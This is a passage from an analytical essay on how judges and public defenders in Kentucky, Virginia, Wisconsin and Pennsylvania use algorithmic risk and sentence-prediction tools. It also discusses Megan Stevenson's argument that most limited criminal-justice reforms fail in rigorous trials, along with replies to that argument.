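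Stevenson and Doleac (2023) report in *The Counterintuitive Consequences of Sex Offender Risk Assessments at Sentencing* that sentences for sexual assault went up, as the state had intended. The tool raised the top of the guideline range for both rape and sexual assault, but it raised the bottom only for sexual assault, which made leniency harder for that offence.

Judges could hardly have learned from the tool that rapists are less dangerous than they had thought, because it only ranks offenders against each other and gives no probabilities. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score shielded judges from blame for a lighter sentence, and several judges told them so. This matches Albright's blame explanation for Kentucky, which seems to apply even to judges whom voters cannot remove.

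With both Virginia tools, judges responded to an unticked box. Sentences rose for drug offenders who were not recommended for leniency and fell for rapists who were not recommended for harsher sentences.

### Should judges follow the tools more closely?

Yi-Jen "Ian" Ho, a management scientist at Tulane, takes a more hopeful view of Virginia. Tulane University's press release *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* (2024) describes his study of more than 50,000 drug, fraud and larceny convictions there. Among low-risk offenders, a recommendation for diversion raised the chance of staying out of jail or prison by 16% in drug cases, 11% in fraud cases and 6% in larceny cases.

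This is compatible with no net change. Ho measured the recommendation's effect on the people who received it, and Stevenson and Doleac also found an effect on them. Such a comparison doesn't count any extra harshness towards people who did not receive the recommendation. If those people are the comparison group, their longer sentences make the recommendation appear to reduce sentences more than it did.

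Ho also argues that following the tool reduces reoffending. About 14% of offenders reoffended when judges accepted a recommendation for diversion, compared with 25.71% when judges jailed them anyway. But judges chose whom to jail, and the press release mentions no adjustment for what they knew beyond the score. The higher figure could therefore reflect risks that judges spotted and the tool missed. For example, a judge might jail a low-scoring defendant who tells the court about a worsening addiction, and that person may well be more likely to reoffend whatever the sentence.

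Stevenson and Doleac's comparison at the cutoff largely avoids this problem, and it gives the opposite result. People just above the cutoff, who went to jail more often, were about 8 percentage points less likely to face a new felony charge within three years. That is suspiciously large for a 6-point difference in incarceration, even allowing for longer sentences, and the effect on new convictions was not statistically significant. Still, the comparison doesn't support the idea that jailing these people caused more crime.

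But Ho also found that judges turned down the tool's recommendation more often for black offenders, who were 6% less likely than similar white offenders to get an alternative punishment and served about a month longer on average.

Better evidence for compliance comes from bail. *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment Instruments* (Anwar, Engberg and colleagues, 2024) compares judges instead of individual decisions. Judges who usually followed the tool released more than three times as many defendants as those who seldom did, yet recidivism was no higher and racial gaps were smaller. Compliant judges may differ from the others in ways that affect these results. For example, the area a judge represents predicts compliance. But the findings are hard to reconcile with the idea that judges mostly override a tool because they know better.

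Some of Virginia's low compliance reflected a lack of alternative punishments rather than judges' views of the score. Research by Garrett and colleagues suggests that judges divert more low-risk defendants where the county has options such as mental health treatment. Garrett and Monahan also found that judges' use of the tool was "highly variable" and their attitudes divided. One judge remarked, "I also don't go to psychics." In a statewide survey, only half said they always or almost always considered the results.

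Meredith Farrar-Owens, the director of the sentencing commission, has pointed to plea agreements. Almost nine in ten felony convictions in Virginia come from guilty pleas, and in many of these cases the prosecutor and the defence have already agreed on the sentence. Commission staff told Stevenson and Doleac that courts are less likely to fill in the worksheet in such cases. Prosecutors therefore exercise some of the discretion that appears to belong to judges. This also makes Virginia a weaker test of the theory about elections, because the state elects its chief prosecutors.

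Farrar-Owens has also said that the aim was to divert low-risk offenders without increasing crime. By that standard, risk assessment did not have to reduce recidivism to succeed, but it did have to reduce incarceration, which it failed to do.

Supporters of the tools infer that legislatures should give judges less discretion to depart from them. The appendix simulates four versions of full compliance, which makes it possible to test this. The table shows the change in the chance of incarceration in percentage points. The first row gives the actual change, with the age and race figures from the working paper.

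| Rule | All eligible defendants | Under-23s relative to older | Black relative to white |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | +1.0 | +4.2 | −1.4 |
| No jail for low risk; actual sentences for the rest | −19.3 | +12.1 | +3.4 |
| No jail for low risk, or 12 months if the guidelines said prison; actual sentences for the rest | −7.3 | +7.6 | −0.2 |
| As above, but average sentences for the rest | +4.7 | +11.4 | −2.3 |
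| No jail for low risk; average sentences for the rest | −7.3 | +15.8 | +1.2 |

Unlike the real reform, three of the four rules would have cut incarceration. The exception is probably an artefact of giving everyone an average sentence, which is almost never zero and so sends nearly everyone to jail for at least some time. None of the changes in racial disparities is clearly different from zero. Young defendants would fare worse relative to older ones under every rule.

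Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that less incarceration would also slightly increase recidivism in the simulation, which assumes that people whom judges jailed would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score. If judges were jailing the riskier people at each score, the true increase would be larger.

The objection about youth is weaker than it looks against the first simulated rule. That rule makes diversion compulsory for low-risk people and leaves every other sentence alone, so no young defendant gets a longer sentence than before. Young defendants are worse off only relative to older ones, who qualify for diversion more often. A legislature that wants fewer people in prison could reasonably accept that. The idea also has support in the 2017 revision of the Model Penal Code, a template for state legislation. *Assessing Risk*, an article that Garrett and Monahan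 wrote for judges, quotes its provision that sentencing commissions should develop tools to identify people of unusually low risk.

But the 19-point fall is surely too optimistic. Under the rule, judges and prosecutors could still be harsher with everyone above the line, which is how they seem to have offset the original reform. They would also have more to offset, because the rule would force them to divert far more people.

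A section of the Code of Virginia, *Use of artificial intelligence-based tool*, now requires the judge or other responsible official to make every decision about sentencing, bail and parole. Its definition of a tool covers algorithms that generate recommendations or predictions, so the legislature would probably have to amend it before making diversion based on risk scores compulsory.

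## Public defenders, other courts and Stevenson's wider doubt about reform

Kentucky and Virginia gave judges tools that the judges had not asked for. Public defenders, who represent people too poor to hire a lawyer, ought to be more willing to use predictive tools. Most criminal cases end in a plea bargain, and a lawyer who could forecast the likely sentence could better judge when to advise a client to accept an offer.

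### Software that lawyers hardly used

By January 2016 Stevenson and David Abrams, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania's law school, had built software that used facts such as the offence and criminal record to estimate the range of outcomes a client might face. Abrams was looking for a defender's office to test it. Simple Justice's *Would You Be A Tool To Validate A Tool?* (2016), a post on a criminal defence lawyer's blog, reprints the email he sent. Abrams wanted to choose at random which lawyers got the software first and which of them showed the results to clients.

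The blogger replied furiously that no lawyer may risk a client's freedom to find out whether a professor's program works. A reader noticed a narrower problem, that some lawyers in the trial might have a forecast they could not share with the client they were advising. Another lawyer defended the idea, pointing out that insurers had used similar models for years and that the defender would still make the judgment.

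A public defender in Harris County, Texas, turned down what was probably the same proposal. Writing on publicdefenders.us, the defender argued that the value of a plea offer depends on too many details, which change from court to court. The defender also argued that an office whose lawyers can't fully investigate their cases has too many cases, and that software for plea bargaining "sends the wrong message". But the defender supported using the PSA for bail, because bail decisions are simpler and courts can change them later.

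In *Barriers to Adopting Predictive Algorithms* (2026), Abrams, Collopy, Stevenson and two colleagues describe a field experiment in which they gave sentence-prediction software to other public defenders, who had expressed strong interest in it. In tests, the algorithm predicted sentences more accurately than the defenders did, but they used it so little that the researchers could not measure its effect on sentencing.

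Low use makes an experiment much less likely to detect an effect. Suppose, for example, that a forecast shortens sentences by 10% when a lawyer looks at it, but lawyers look in only one case in twenty. The average effect across all cases is then 0.5%. The sample needed to detect an effect is inversely proportional to the square of its size, so the researchers would need 400 times as many cases as if everyone had used the software. The experiment therefore can't show whether forecasts help clients, but it does show that offering a good forecast to interested lawyers may not be enough to get them to use it.

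Abrams and colleagues interviewed lawyers to find out why. Many were reluctant to change how they worked, partly out of habit and partly because they doubted the benefit. Some distrusted the algorithm because it lacked facts they had. Designing the software also involved ethical choices that could reduce trust. One such choice could be whether to include race. If local judges sentence black defendants more harshly, a forecast that includes race may be more accurate, but it will also encourage black clients to accept worse deals.

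The complaint about missing facts is reasonable up to a point. A lawyer who knows that the main witness has disappeared has important information that the software lacks. But this is a reason to combine the two forecasts, and the lawyers mostly ignored the software's. Suppose the lawyer's forecasts are typically off by 10 months and the software's by 8. If their errors are unrelated, a simple average of the two will typically be off by only 6.4 months. If the errors overlap a good deal, with a correlation of 0.5, the average will be off by 7.8 months, which is barely better than the software alone but clearly better than the lawyer.

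Ordinary inertia seems to have been enough to limit the software's effect on public defenders. The software was meant to help them get better deals for clients, which was already their goal, so the explanations for Kentucky and Virginia don't fit well here. Kentucky's judges had to worry about voters, and Virginia's judges had goals that conflicted with the risk score.

### Will AI change legal work slowly?

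Abrams and colleagues infer that AI may change legal work more slowly than people commonly think. They had a draft of their paper, "The Robots Aren't Taking over yet", by January 2025, and their software only forecast sentences. General AI models can also draft, search and summarise, so inertia can favour using them. A busy lawyer saves a few minutes by ignoring a sentence forecast, but has to watch hours of police video after ignoring a program that can summarise it.

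Some prosecutors' offices already report using AI to draft charging documents and analyse evidence, according to Pulvino, Sutton and Naddeo in *Hiding in Plain Sight*. Vendors promise to "turn 1 day" of work "into 1 hour".

Defenders seem more hesitant. *Why Public Defense Should Incorporate AI Carefully* (Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) draws on interviews with 17 defenders, whose concerns included hallucinations, or facts and citations that a model makes up. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), the academic account of the interviews, reports that defenders saw the most promise in sorting through digital evidence and the least in courtroom work and defence strategy. They also wanted a person to check every output.

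The sentence predictor was meant to help defenders advise clients on pleas, which is strategic work, where they least want help. Seventeen interviews can't show how many defenders now use AI, and Stammbach and Henderson were still urging offices in August 2026 to start thinking about adoption. The forecast of slow change looks sound for software that advises lawyers on what to decide, but much weaker for software that does their paperwork.

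### Judges in Wisconsin and Pennsylvania

Dane County, Wisconsin, ran an experiment close to the one Stevenson and Doleac had proposed in 2016, but randomised cases instead of judges. The judge received the PSA score and recommendation in some cases and decided without them in the others. Preliminary data showed little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on what defendants did afterwards. There were hints that the PSA made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men whom it rated as risky. If so, the small average effect partly hid changes in opposite directions, as in Virginia.

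Later results were worse for the tool. The PSA did not make decisions about cash bail more accurate, and following the PSA alone would have been less accurate than leaving the decision to the judge. This counts against the assumption that judges lose the benefit of a good prediction when they don't follow the tool. It does not refute Kleinberg and colleagues, whose machine-learning model was far more elaborate than the nine-factor PSA.

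The trial could also have understated the tool's influence. Raji and Liu (2025) warn that the details of an experiment can change how people respond to predictions, and therefore the size of the effect that researchers measure. A judge who sees the PSA in one case may learn what it counts and apply the same reasoning to a later case without a score, which would make the two groups of cases look more alike. Randomising judges, as Stevenson and Doleac suggested, would reduce this problem but require many more judges.

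The value of overriding a tool also depends on the judge. Economists who studied bail decisions elsewhere found that about 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than chance. The other 10% beat the algorithm, and seemed to make better use of information it lacked and to overreact less to striking events. Strict compliance would therefore improve most judges' predictions in that court but worsen those of the best judges. A court that tracked the results of overrides could in principle give more freedom to the judges who use it well, but it would need many cases per judge to tell skill from luck.

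Judges in Pennsylvania mostly ignored a sentencing tool. Dasha Pruss interviewed 23 judges and other officials there for *Ghosting the Machine* (2023). In a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Pruss says the most common reason was that judges did not find the tool "particularly, um… helpful".

Pruss traces this mainly to how the courts were organised, and much less to distrust of algorithms. Counties had their own habits about pre-sentence reports, which give the judge background on a defendant, and judges were poorly informed about the tool. The state's sentencing commission had also cut the tool back after years of objections from activists, lawyers and academics, so the critics helped to produce the small effect. The Pennsylvania result therefore doesn't prove that they worried too much, because the original tool might have done more.

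### Harm without a measured effect

Critics can accept most of these findings and still object to the tools. The sociologist Sino Esthappan finds that judges use scores selectively to justify their decisions. For example, a judge might already have decided to jail one defendant and release another with the same middling score, and then cite the score only in the first case. A study of outcomes would find no effect, because the judge would have made the same decisions without the tool. But the first defendant's lawyer would now have to argue against a number that looks scientific.

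Selective use can also help defendants. Albright thought Kentucky's recommendations protected judges from blame for releasing people, and Virginia's judges seem to have used low scores for the same protection when giving shorter sentences. Interviews like Esthappan's can reveal selective use, but they cannot show whether it puts more people in jail than it gets out.

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argues that promising a human will always make the final decision legitimises flawed tools, because it reassures the public without fixing the flaws. Virginia's law requiring an official to make every sentencing, bail and parole decision is one such promise. The evidence on overrides supports Green. Judges do depart from the tools, but if most of their departures are no better than chance, they are not reliably catching the tools' mistakes.

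The same evidence also counts against the fear that judges will do whatever the computer recommends. *Ghosting the Machine* criticises earlier research for assuming this without evidence. Pruss still opposes the tools, partly because they take a lot of resources and have not shown benefits in practice, an objection that becomes stronger the less the tools change court outcomes.

### Stevenson's general theory of failed reforms

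Stevenson (2023), in *Cause, Effect, and the Structure of the Social World*, makes the much broader claim that most limited reforms in criminal justice have little lasting effect when researchers test them well. Stevenson relies mainly on randomised trials, in which researchers choose by lot who receives a programme and compare them with people who don't, partly because journals are more willing to publish disappointing results from trials than from other studies.

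A 2006 survey by two criminologists collected 122 trials from the previous fifty years. The trials tested programmes ranging from counselling and job training to boot camps, and each had at least 100 participants and measured offending. Only 29 (24%) found a statistically significant benefit, and 77 (63%) found any change in the desired direction.

Those numbers support "most" better than "nearly all". Suppose, as a rough calculation, that each programme either worked or did nothing. If a trial had an 80% chance of detecting a programme that worked, then about 27% of the programmes must have worked to produce 29 significant benefits. About 64% of the trials should then have pointed in the right direction, which is very close to the real figure. Stevenson notes that many of the trials may have been too small to detect real effects reliably. But if the chance of detection was only 40%, then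 57% of the programmes must have worked and 76% of the trials should have pointed in the right direction, which is higher than the real figure. So perhaps a quarter of the programmes did something, and the true share is probably lower because some failed trials were never published.

Even reforms that succeeded in one trial often failed in others. In Minneapolis, police responding to domestic violence calls arrested a randomly selected group of suspects and only advised or separated the others. Arrest sharply reduced repeat incidents over the next six months, and the result helped spread mandatory arrest laws across the country. Only one of six later trials found a significant benefit. Project HOPE in Hawaii punished every breach of probation quickly but mildly, for example with a day in jail. In its first trial, drug use and time behind bars fell by large amounts. Courts adopted the approach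 in at least 160 places before trials at five other sites found no detectable improvement.

Summer jobs for teenagers are an exception. They have reduced contact with the justice system in several cities, though they don't seem to raise later wages. Concentrating police patrols on small high-crime areas also reduces reported crime there a little.

Stevenson compares a typical reform to pushing an orange up the side of a bowl, where it rolls back once you let go. She calls the forces that pull it back "stabilizers". A job-training programme may get someone work for a few months, but whatever made work hard to find is still there when the programme ends. Reformers hope for a "cascade", in which the job leads to housing, the housing to stability and so on, but Stevenson thinks this is rare.

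She also says that these terms only restate her evidence without explaining it. The algorithm cases help explain it. Kentucky's judges drifted back to their old habits, Virginia's offset leniency for some defendants with severity for others, and the defenders barely started. Something similar happened in child protection, where a predictive model made staff less likely to open low-risk cases, but mostly in its early months.

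In these cases, though, the pull came largely from the professionals who were supposed to carry out the reform, while in the job-training example it comes from the economy around the person the reform is meant to help. The difference matters because a state can change how it appoints, monitors or instructs its judges far more easily than it can change a segregated labour market.

Stevenson's theory excludes direct effects, such as food relieving hunger, which can be known without an experiment. Release from jail is also a direct effect if a judge grants it. Much of her pessimism about small reforms might therefore not apply to a law that required the release of low-risk defendants, at least in its effect on jail numbers. A reduction in crime would be the kind of indirect benefit she doubts.

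Stevenson mainly criticizes what she calls the engineer's view, the belief that researchers can identify which interventions work and then apply them anywhere. She cites the example of Arnold Ventures, the philanthropy behind the PSA, which says it funds the spread of ideas once they are "tested, validated, and proven efficacious". She discloses that it has funded some of her research.

People who want change can still give others what they directly need, such as food, homes or jobs. They can keep making small changes and accept that the benefits may be too small to see. Or they can seek systemic reform, which nobody can test in advance, so "we are flying half-blind". "The paper is not saying 'nothing works ever,'" Stevenson says in Social Science Space's *Megan Stevenson on Why Interventions in the Criminal Justice System Don’t Work*.

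She thinks the pattern extends beyond criminal justice, though not to medicine, where drugs and vaccines clearly have large effects that recur in many places. In October 2025 she presented the argument to education researchers in a lecture. She had already named education in the 2023 article as a field where trials rarely find large or lasting benefits.

### The replies in Vital City

The online magazine Vital City asked about a dozen social scientists to respond. Some largely agreed. Vital City's *The Hubris of Social Scientists* calls Stevenson's core claim correct in criminal justice and other fields. Others accepted the facts but found them less discouraging. Conversable Economist's *Pushback on pessimism about randomized controlled trials* (2024) quotes several of these replies. Sherry Glied points out that fewer than 2% of the drugs that academics investigate in preclinical trials win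 approval. Social problems are also very old, so earlier reformers have probably already found most of the easy solutions.

Aaron Chalfin asks why a reform has to be transformational to count, when a 5% or 10% improvement may be well worth having. This is also a fair challenge to how people read the algorithm studies. Kentucky's initial rise in pretrial release was small compared with what was expected from full compliance, but while it lasted, four more of every hundred defendants were out of jail.

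Philip Cook and Jens Ludwig argue that giving up on modest reforms in favor of bold ones means "a giant leap into the unknown", because bold reforms often have no evidence behind them. Stevenson concedes this uncertainty. Her evidence shows that modest reforms usually disappoint, but it gives no reason to expect bold ones to succeed.

The fullest defence of trials is Vital City's *Causal Research*, by a researcher who used to work with domestic violence victims in a Nashville prosecutor's office. The researcher doubts that publication bias in trials is as large as Stevenson's argument requires, because trials are expensive and funders demand reports. This objection fails because Stevenson chose trials for their lower publication bias, and 93 of the 122 trials in the survey were written up despite finding no significant benefit. If there are more failures that went unpublished, her case is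 stronger.

The author is more persuasive about what a failed replication means. Each trial compares a programme with whatever the city was doing before, so the results can differ between two cities even if the programme is identical and works equally well in both. In Kentucky, for example, the PSA made no difference, but it was replacing another tool, so the result is little evidence of what it would do in a court that had never used one.

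Failed replications can also improve policy. After the seven arrest trials, researchers worked out whom arrest helped and whom it harmed, and recommended repealing mandatory arrest laws in favour of structured police discretion. Many places adopted more flexible policies. The author objects that the evidence came only after the laws had spread, and proposes running trials faster and in more places before expanding a programme. Testing risk assessment tools in more places would help, since judges and local rules vary so much. Faster trials are riskier, because they could miss a decline in compliance like the one in Kentucky.
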